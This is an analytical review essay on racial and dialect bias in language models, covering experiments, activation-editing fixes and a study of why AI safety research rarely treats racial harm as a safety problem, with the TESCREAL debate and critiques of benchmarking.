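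The hireability result in the dialect experiment comes from only 15 pairs of texts, all written for the study. The question about professional tone is also ambiguous, because a model's answer could accurately reflect that many employers consider the dialect unprofessional. That explanation cannot justify linking the dialect to intelligence, because the two are unrelated.

Törnberg suggests that developers corrected for names because anyone can test for bias by swapping "Emily" for "Lakisha", whereas fewer people test dialect. This is plausible, but the study did not compare models before and after alignment training. An employer who audited one of these models by swapping names would find no bias against Black applicants, and might then use it on cover letters without testing for dialect bias. Developers' safety tests may also miss the problem, since *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026)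 found that race-focused papers appear mostly at ethics conferences and that safety research seldom counts racial bias as a safety harm.

The way an employer uses a model can make the gap larger. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate tweets from the same paired collection on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness, using a scale of 1 to 5. The models favoured standard English when they rated each tweet separately, mostly by small or moderate amounts. The gaps usually grew when the models saw both versions together, by an average of 52% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Employers compare applicants, so tests that rate one text at a time may underestimate the gap.

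Kondapally and colleagues also report a result that seems to contradict Hofmann and colleagues. In side-by-side comparisons, telling the models which dialect each tweet was in often increased the bias, so overt prejudice was at least as large as covert prejudice. But Hofmann and colleagues named a group of people, African Americans, while Kondapally and colleagues named a way of writing. Alignment training may have reduced the prejudice models show when the group is named without affecting the prejudice they show when the dialect is named.

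They then tried to remove the bias from one model, Llama 3.1 8B, by training it to give both versions of a tweet the score it had given the standard English one. When the model rated tweets separately, the training reduced the gap for about half the traits. When it compared tweets side by side, the training reduced the gap for four traits and increased it for eight. The result is discouraging because training a model on the pairs it gets wrong is about the most direct correction available, but the evidence comes from one small model and one method.

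Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, describe a 1999 experiment in which one speaker phoned the same landlords in three dialects. In mostly white areas, the speaker got fewer appointments when using African American or Chicano English. Abdullah and Orji gave ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, 260 messages in four versions: standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They asked the models to describe the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate.

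The models were about 24% more likely to describe a neighbour with negative adjectives if the neighbour wrote in African American English rather than standard American English, but only about 3% more likely for a tenant. They were more than twice as likely to describe a neighbour as "foreign" if the neighbour wrote in Nigerian Pidgin. Nigerian Standard English drew fewer negative adjectives than standard American English. Both Nigerian varieties suggest the same nationality and race, so the models seem to respond partly to a dialect's prestige.

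These results are weaker than they first look. In a control test, Abdullah and Orji found that the effects of dialect were only modestly larger than those of trivial preferences, such as liking red or blue. Nigerian Pidgin also made both "loud" and "quiet" more probable for a roommate, which no stereotype would explain. The models had more trouble predicting text in African American English and Pidgin, so some of the measured prejudice may just reflect that difficulty. Somebody could still lose a flat because of it, but the remedy for the difficulty would be more text in the dialect, which would not necessarily remove a stereotype.

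### Looking for race inside the model

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) studied how a model processes race before it answers. They compared Llama 3 70B with and without alignment training. In an explicit test, they asked how far the model agreed that "black" was related to words such as "revolver". In an implicit test, they asked it to match "black" and "white" with pleasant and unpleasant words, or with weapons and harmless objects.

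| Test | Before alignment | After alignment | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit: agrees with the negative link to "black" | 49.6% | 8.1% | About 0% |
| Implicit: matches "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% | About 50% |

Sun and colleagues think that alignment training made the model less likely to interpret "black" and "white" as possible references to race, and that its training against racism therefore did not take effect. They found support for this in the smaller Llama 3 8B, where the aligned version represented the two words more like colours. When they replaced its internal representation of the words with one taken from a prompt that was clearly about race, the share of negative matches for "black" fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

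This ingenious experiment may not have measured racism. Revolvers are often black, and English speakers talk of black moods and dark days. When Sun and colleagues specified that they meant colours, the 70B model's result hardly changed (93.6%). When they used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the share fell to 38.5%, a bias the other way. A safer reading is that alignment training works when the model recognises race and can fail when it doesn't. That would also help explain the results on dialect, where nobody mentions race.

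Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, took the opposite approach and removed race from the model's calculations. They had models use real CVs to decide whom to interview, changing only the names. With a short prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, the models showed almost no bias. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, consistently favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

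Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the candidate's apparent race or sex. The model's written reasoning did not mention race or sex in any of these cases.

Their correction edits the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it turns text into as it works. They averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and used the difference as a "race direction". They then moved every application to the midpoint along that direction. If Black candidates averaged 6 on this scale and white candidates 2, the edit would set everyone to 4 and leave the rest of the activations unchanged. They did the same for sex.

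The edit reduced the gaps in the four open-weight models to under 2.5 points, and usually under 1. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a historically Black college's alumni group, although it was built from other texts. It would be valuable to know whether it also works for dialect, where the models' bias is against Black people.

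In this experiment, the edit removed an advantage for Black applicants. Most employers would want that, and American law generally requires it. Supporters of algorithmic reparation might object, but the advantage was a poor form of repair because nobody had chosen it and it appeared or disappeared depending on the wording of the prompt.

A model can also give equal results while representing race internally. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave models 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that were identical except for a Black-sounding or white-sounding name. The models approved both groups at the same rate. Inside Google's Gemma 3, however, the difference between the two groups' activations grew through most of the model's layers. The researchers could reverse nearly all decisions of some kinds by amplifying this difference and adding it back at a sensitive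 layer. The effect was much stronger in one racial direction than in the other, and in another model, Qwen2.5, the stronger direction was reversed.

They conclude that auditors should examine a model's internal workings as well as its decisions. That is sensible where someone might tamper with a model, and they also found that hostile prompts or a little retraining could bring the bias out. But the decisions were equal for the people in the 1,500 pairs, and they had amplified the signal by 5 to 40 times, which would not happen to an ordinary application.

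### Deeper in the model, or outside it

People who call a fix superficial can mean two things. Hofmann and colleagues mean that a model keeps biased associations even when its answers are polite. Noble and Benjamin mean that the problem is who owns a technology, what they use it for and how unequal the society around it is. The edit by Karvonen and Marks changes a model's internals, but it doesn't change the model's ownership, its uses or the inequality around it.

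To isolate the effect of a name, Tripathy and Buckmann gave both mortgage applicants in each pair the same income, credit score and loan. Real Black applicants have smaller deposits on average, so a lender could remove all information about race from a model's activations and still reject them far more often. A landlord whose model ignored dialect could still demand three months' rent in advance.

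Correcting the model itself can still matter a great deal. If an employer used one of the models Törnberg tested to screen cover letters, an applicant could be turned down because of their dialect, whatever happened to the wealth gap. Abandoning the model would not necessarily help that applicant, since human landlords and employers also judge people by how they speak. A fair test would compare the model with the recruiter it would replace, but none of these studies did this.

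Whether anyone makes the correction also depends on conditions outside the model. Models learn stereotypes from text that people wrote, so developers may have to repeat the correction for each new model. An internal edit also requires access to the model's activations. An employer can edit an open-weight model it downloads, but it has to rely on the owner to edit a closed model it rents. Ownership therefore matters for language models much as Noble said it did for search engines.

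Even a model without any racial associations might be the wrong tool. Hofmann and colleagues call the use of language models in hiring and criminal justice "inherently problematic", and say they tested such decisions only to see how dialect would affect them. They also warn that developers and users may take the decline in overt prejudice as a sign that they have solved racism in language models. This is a version of the legitimation claim. Researchers could test it by showing one group of employers an audit based on names and another an audit that also covered dialect, then asking both whether they would buy the model.

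### Changing who sets the standard

In most of this work, researchers or companies decide what counts as a good answer, but Wang and colleagues want people who work outside the prison system to decide. They interviewed nine American practitioners of restorative and transformative justice. Restorative justice brings together people who have caused harm and those they have hurt to repair the harm. Transformative justice also tries to change the conditions that led to it. Six of them then imagined, in a group session, how technology could help them mediate conflicts.

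The researchers drew six principles from this, such as "Violence creates more violence", and turned them into 12 questions about a model's output. One is whether the output identifies when the courts or a university office would make the harm worse, and helps to find an alternative. Another is whether it accounts for unequal power between the people in a conflict. A commercial model could pass every test of dialect bias and still do badly on these questions, for example by recommending that everyone call the police.

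As of 2025, the researchers planned to run GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a model called Change Agent ten times on each of a set of realistic tasks. People with experience of social justice work would choose between two answers at a time and rate each against the 12 questions. The 2025 paper reports no results, so it provides no evidence about any of these models.

A developer could easily train a model to satisfy some of the questions without improving its advice. One is whether the model avoids words such as "punishment" and "should", and another gives the example of writing "folks" instead of "guys". Earlier training similarly removed insults without removing bias against a dialect. The questions about power and alternatives to the courts are harder to satisfy superficially, though raters may disagree about the answers. Nine practitioners also cannot speak for everyone affected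 by a conflict, and some victims would want the police involved.

The practitioners wanted modest help with emails, agendas and records of their work, partly because funders ask for statistics. Most of the uses they chose kept the model away from the people in conflict. Wang and colleagues intend to pick the simplest and most accessible model that meets the practitioners' needs, and may later build one around the community's principles. If the practitioners end up using a commercial model instead, a company will still own it and can change it without asking them, even though they chose the test it had to pass.

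## AI safety research: whose harm counts as catastrophe

Developers of large language models test them for many dangers, but rarely give racial prejudice high priority. Most of these tests come from AI safety, a research field concerned with misuse of powerful AI systems, misalignment (a system pursuing aims its developers did not intend) and people losing control of such systems. Fairness research belongs to a separate field, AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The critics in earlier sections complained that fairness researchers understood racial harm too narrowly, and some critics now complain that safety researchers leave it out.

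The boundary between the fields matters because companies act on it. Large AI developers publish frameworks that say which test results would lead them to add safeguards or hold back a model. As Silva and Oduro point out, these frameworks mostly cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most have no trigger for racial harm. If a company discovered that its model treated Black housing applicants much worse than white ones, most of these frameworks would not require it to do anything.

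### Wynter's "Man"

Silva and Oduro take their explanation from the Jamaican novelist and philosopher Sylvia Wynter. In a 2003 essay, Wynter argued that Western thought treats one kind of person, the white, middle-class, rational man, as if he stood for all human beings. She calls this figure "Man" and this treatment his "overrepresentation". Religious societies had defined human beings by contrast with God, gods or ancestors, but secular Western thinkers defined them by contrast with people they considered less than human, including Black and Indigenous people, and used this definition to justify slavery and colonial conquest.

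Scholars in Black studies use "anti-Blackness" to mean the treatment of Black people as less than fully human, and hold that it underlies modern institutions. If Wynter is right, someone can sincerely try to protect humanity while thinking of only part of it. Silva and Oduro think this happens in AI safety, where researchers decide which harms count as catastrophes and which as mere bias.

A theory this broad is hard to test, since almost any neglect of Black people would fit it. Silva and Oduro derived three expectations from it and said what would contradict each one:

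- Research on racial harm will stay out of the conferences where safety researchers publish. This fails if such research grows there alongside safety.
- Safety researchers will rely on measurements of models. This fails if they use evidence from participants, deployed systems and audits about as often as ethics researchers do.
- Researchers will describe racial harm as bias and not as a safety problem, even when safety methods cause it. This fails if they describe it in safety terms.

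### What 69,290 papers contain

The study covers the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences deal with machine learning or language processing. The other three deal with ethics and society and published 2.5% of the papers.

Language models sorted the papers in two stages. A cheap model first assigned each paper to ethics, safety, reliability or general machine learning, and kept doubtful cases as ethics or safety, which left 8,374 papers. A related model then reviewed these with longer instructions. It dropped papers in which ethics or safety was only a side issue, and recorded the methods, harms and treatment of race in the rest. This left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

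The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). That year it overtook the number of ethics papers, which was 1,213.

| Share of papers that | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11% | 78% |
| Use automated metrics | 94% | 69% |
| Include a study of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Draw on deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
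| Include an audit | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Name Black or African-diaspora communities | 0% | 1.8% |

Only eight safety papers mentioned race, six of them just as an attribute in a dataset. Ethics papers seldom named Black communities either, but at the same rate, about 40 safety papers would have done so.

All three expectations held. Of the 254 papers across both fields that focused on race, 55% appeared at the three ethics conferences, compared with 34% of all ethics papers. Only three of the 254 described racial harm in safety terms. One of these, on the history of community road safety, also named Black communities, but it too appeared at an ethics conference.

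Another finding fits the theory less well. Silva and Oduro say that safety researchers worry about catastrophes that would reach "Man", yet hardly any safety papers were about catastrophes. Only 28 dealt with controlling AI systems, scheming by AI systems, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Most examined how models work internally, how to attack them or how to train them. Perhaps conference reviewers favour work that needs only a model and a set of test questions, which would put fieldwork on racial harm at a disadvantage regardless of anyone's views on race. Much safety work is also published elsewhere. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside universities.

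### How far the definitions produce the result

The contrast between 11% and 78% is weaker than it looks. Under the study's instructions, neither catastrophic risk alone nor generic "harmful content" counted as harm to people. A paper on stopping terrorists from using AI to design a virus could therefore count as mentioning no harm to people, even if the virus might kill millions. The instructions also defined ethics papers as research on harms to people and groups, which made a high figure for ethics almost certain. The contrast shows that the two fields discuss different harms, but not that safety researchers care less about people.

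The definitions also partly explain why race appears so little in safety papers. The model had to label papers on social bias in language models as ethics, unless they treated bias mainly as a safety problem. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and rely on three measures that they consider independent of the labels. The first, how often safety papers mention race, is not really independent, because the labels determine which papers count as safety. The second, the vocabulary used for racial harm in abstracts, is better, but researchers can hardly describe discrimination without ethics words such as "bias". The third, where race-focused papers are published, is the most reliable, because conferences chose papers without knowing about the study.

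A broader definition of safety might have turned up more papers on race. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, classified many of the same papers and counted work on robustness as safety. Silva and Oduro compared the two classifications. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety, Silva and Oduro's method put 27% in safety and 63% in reliability or general machine learning, where they did not look for race. Silva and Oduro chose the narrow definition because company frameworks use it. That definition suits a study of what companies will act on, but it is less suited to judging everyone who works on safety.

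To check the labels, they had Gemma 4, a model from another developer, classify samples of the papers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.91 for whether a paper named Black communities and 0.70 for whether it mentioned harm to people, but only 0.46 for whether safety or ethics was important enough to keep the paper in the study. One author then judged 131 disagreements and agreed with the study's label in 96. In all four errors about naming Black communities, the study had missed a paper that named them, so its count is probably a little low. The count also leaves out any paper that discusses race only in the main text.

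Ordinary specialisation would predict much the same results as Wynter's theory. A good way to tell the two explanations apart would be to count how often safety papers mention other groups, such as children, women or speakers of minority languages. If the papers often mention them but never mention Black people, that would support Wynter's theory. If they rarely mention any group, specialisation would explain the omission of Black people just as well.

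### The charge of descent from eugenics

Silva and Oduro also think the omission has a history. They cite a 2024 paper by Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades*, and the philosopher Émile Torres. Gebru and Torres asked why companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost any intellectual task. They concluded that the goal has its roots in Anglo-American eugenics, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR. They say the eugenicists' racism and other attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI.

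"TESCREAL" stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Some of these movements hope to enhance or surpass human beings through technology. Others try to reason better or do more good, including for people in the distant future. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarizes the paper in which Gebru and Torres allege that these movements descend from eugenics. In their account, Francis Galton and his followers wanted to improve the population by controlling who had children. Twentieth-century eugenicists then developed transhumanism, and from the 1990s genetic engineering allowed a second wave to imagine improving people within a single generation. As evidence that the old attitudes survive, Gebru and Torres cite a preoccupation with IQ, statements by leading figures and support for Charles Murray, whose writing on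 race and intelligence many critics call scientific racism.

They also make an argument that does not depend on ancestry. An engineer can test a bridge because its purpose and maximum load are known, but nobody can design adequate tests for a system that is supposed to do everything. They therefore want developers to build systems with well-defined uses. They add that a company can call itself a safety organisation while building what it warns about. This resembles the legitimation claim about fairness audits, but it applies more to companies than to researchers who want those companies to stop.

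Brennan's reply, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that the label captures some assumptions common in Silicon Valley, but objects that Torres treats people who hold one of these beliefs as if they held them all. For instance, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths. An effective altruist may worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) similarly treats the ideas under attack as one conception of AI safety, which people can reject without rejecting safety itself. The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* complains that anyone can discredit an idea by grouping it with bad ones.

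Fear of intelligent machines also has other sources. In 1960, before most of the seven movements existed, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines might come to dominate people, as Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* notes.

An idea's origins cannot show that it is false. Galton also pioneered statistical correlation, which fairness researchers routinely use. But origins can be a good reason to check for inherited assumptions, such as the belief that a single scale of intelligence measures people's worth. To show that these origins still affect research, someone would have to check whether safety researchers with ties to these movements study different harms from those without. Silva and Oduro could not do this because they recorded the content of papers, not their authors' beliefs.

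### Everyone's extinction

Safety researchers can answer that extinction would kill Black people along with everyone else. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that AI will kill all eight billion people, the expected toll is eight million deaths, with every life counting equally. Someone who works to reduce that risk isn't ranking lives by race, just as a cancer researcher isn't ranking heart patients below cancer patients. If the chance were one in a billion, the expected toll would be eight deaths, and other work would look much more urgent. Brennan therefore sees the real dispute with Torres as factual, chiefly about how dangerous AI is.

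Some prominent people go beyond a division of labour and rank present harms below future ones. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance and replied that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told Rolling Stone that machines replacing humans as the most intelligent beings was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Both men were ranking threats rather than people. Still, following Tegmark's reasoning would mean postponing work on every problem short of extinction, which is a poor answer to someone jailed because of a face recognition error.

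Critics also argue that concern about extinction takes money, talent and attention away from present harms. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), call this the Distraction Argument and restate it as premises and a conclusion to test it. Silva and Oduro's figures show little sign of this displacement at the ten conferences. As safety research grew, ethics papers also rose from about 5% to 6% of accepted papers. Race-focused ethics papers rose from 17 to 69, or from about 24 to 34 per 10,000 accepted papers. They might have grown faster if safety research had not grown, and conference papers can't show where funding and political attention went.

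Some company frameworks cover discrimination. NVIDIA's includes "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an independent ethics committee to review such cases. Cohere's includes discriminatory outcomes among the harms of ordinary use. These examples show that other developers could do the same without giving up their work on weapons or loss of control.

A division of labour is a much weaker defence when safety work itself does the harm. Silva and Oduro found papers showing that detoxification, toxicity classifiers and alignment training harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. Researchers presented these findings as ethics research. But those who train a model to be harmless should check whether the training makes it work worse for some users, just as a drug company has to test its own medicines for side effects.

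### Benchmarks and avoidable injustice

Researchers may skip such checks because nothing rewards them for doing the work. A benchmark is a set of test questions with a method of scoring the answers. Laboratories compete for the highest scores, which bring prestige and customers, so work that does not raise a score attracts less effort. Branford and Kraft (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that this system produces four of Young's five forms of oppression.

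They see exploitation when researchers everywhere work to improve benchmark results but large companies are best placed to turn the improvements into products. Marginalisation affects researchers who can't afford enough computing power or who study languages that popular benchmarks ignore. Users are powerless because they have to trust scores they can't check. Their example of cultural imperialism is RealToxicityPrompts, a supposedly neutral benchmark for toxic language. Many researchers have used it, although it depends on a single scoring tool with known biases.

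Some of this stretches Young's theory. A university researcher with few citations is usually much better off than the marginalised people Young had in mind, and Branford and Kraft note that skilled researchers do not fit her account of powerlessness neatly. The theory applies better to the low-paid workers who label test data, and to people whom the tests misrepresent. Branford and Kraft cite a study of 20 question-answering benchmarks, several of which over-represented men and Western places.

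More usefully, they ask who could change the system, borrowing three categories from the political theorist Maeve McKeown. Pure structural injustice is the kind Young described, in which nobody does wrong. Avoidable structural injustice is the kind that powerful agents could end but do not, as when rich states tolerate homelessness. In deliberate structural injustice, powerful agents maintain unjust conditions for their own gain, as when multinational companies lobby to keep garment workers' wages low.

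Branford and Kraft classify benchmarking as avoidable because the largest laboratories know its problems and have the influence to change the standards. This partly solves a difficulty with structural explanations, which can leave so many people responsible that nobody acts. Young's example of Sandy, who faced homelessness although nobody had wronged her, would also count as avoidable in a state that could afford to house her. On this reasoning, developers of leading models have a particular duty to test for dialect prejudice, since they can do so without waiting for the whole field to change.

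### Connecting safety and ethics

Safety and ethics researchers do not often work together. Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship across 6,442 safety and ethics papers from 12 conferences and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. Five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels.

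The two fields are separate, but less so than these figures suggest. About half of authors with two or more papers had used terms from both fields. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields. But the figure was still 53% when the field labels were shuffled, so most of this concentration would exist even without a divide.

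*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues, describes four ways the safety community's ideas developed and spread: online community-building through career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. The same methods could help connect safety research with AI ethics, including questions about race. For example, a funder could offer a prize for removing dialect prejudice from a model, and career advisers could recommend jobs in auditing.

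Roytburg and Miller propose joint conferences with mixed review panels, shared benchmarks and combined methods. Combining methods looks the most promising, because Karvonen and Marks have already used a technique from safety research, editing a model's activations, to shrink racial gaps in simulated hiring. Ethics researchers, in turn, have experience involving the public in design, which could help safety researchers decide which values a model should follow. A shared benchmark might require a model to resist attacks and treat groups equally, but it could also lead developers to focus on raising a fairness score, which Branford and Kraft criticise.

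In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a definition that would remove the boundary by counting any project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. They find it simple and appealing, though at odds with how many safety researchers talk. Under this definition, correcting the hospital program that underestimated Black patients' needs would be safety research. But a new definition could relabel such work without persuading anyone to do more of it. Silva and Oduro also worry that people will use their findings to absorb research on race into safety "on safety's existing terms". Obermeyer and colleagues needed patients' medical records to find the hospital program's bias, and safety researchers who want to study racial harm will need similar evidence from outside the model.
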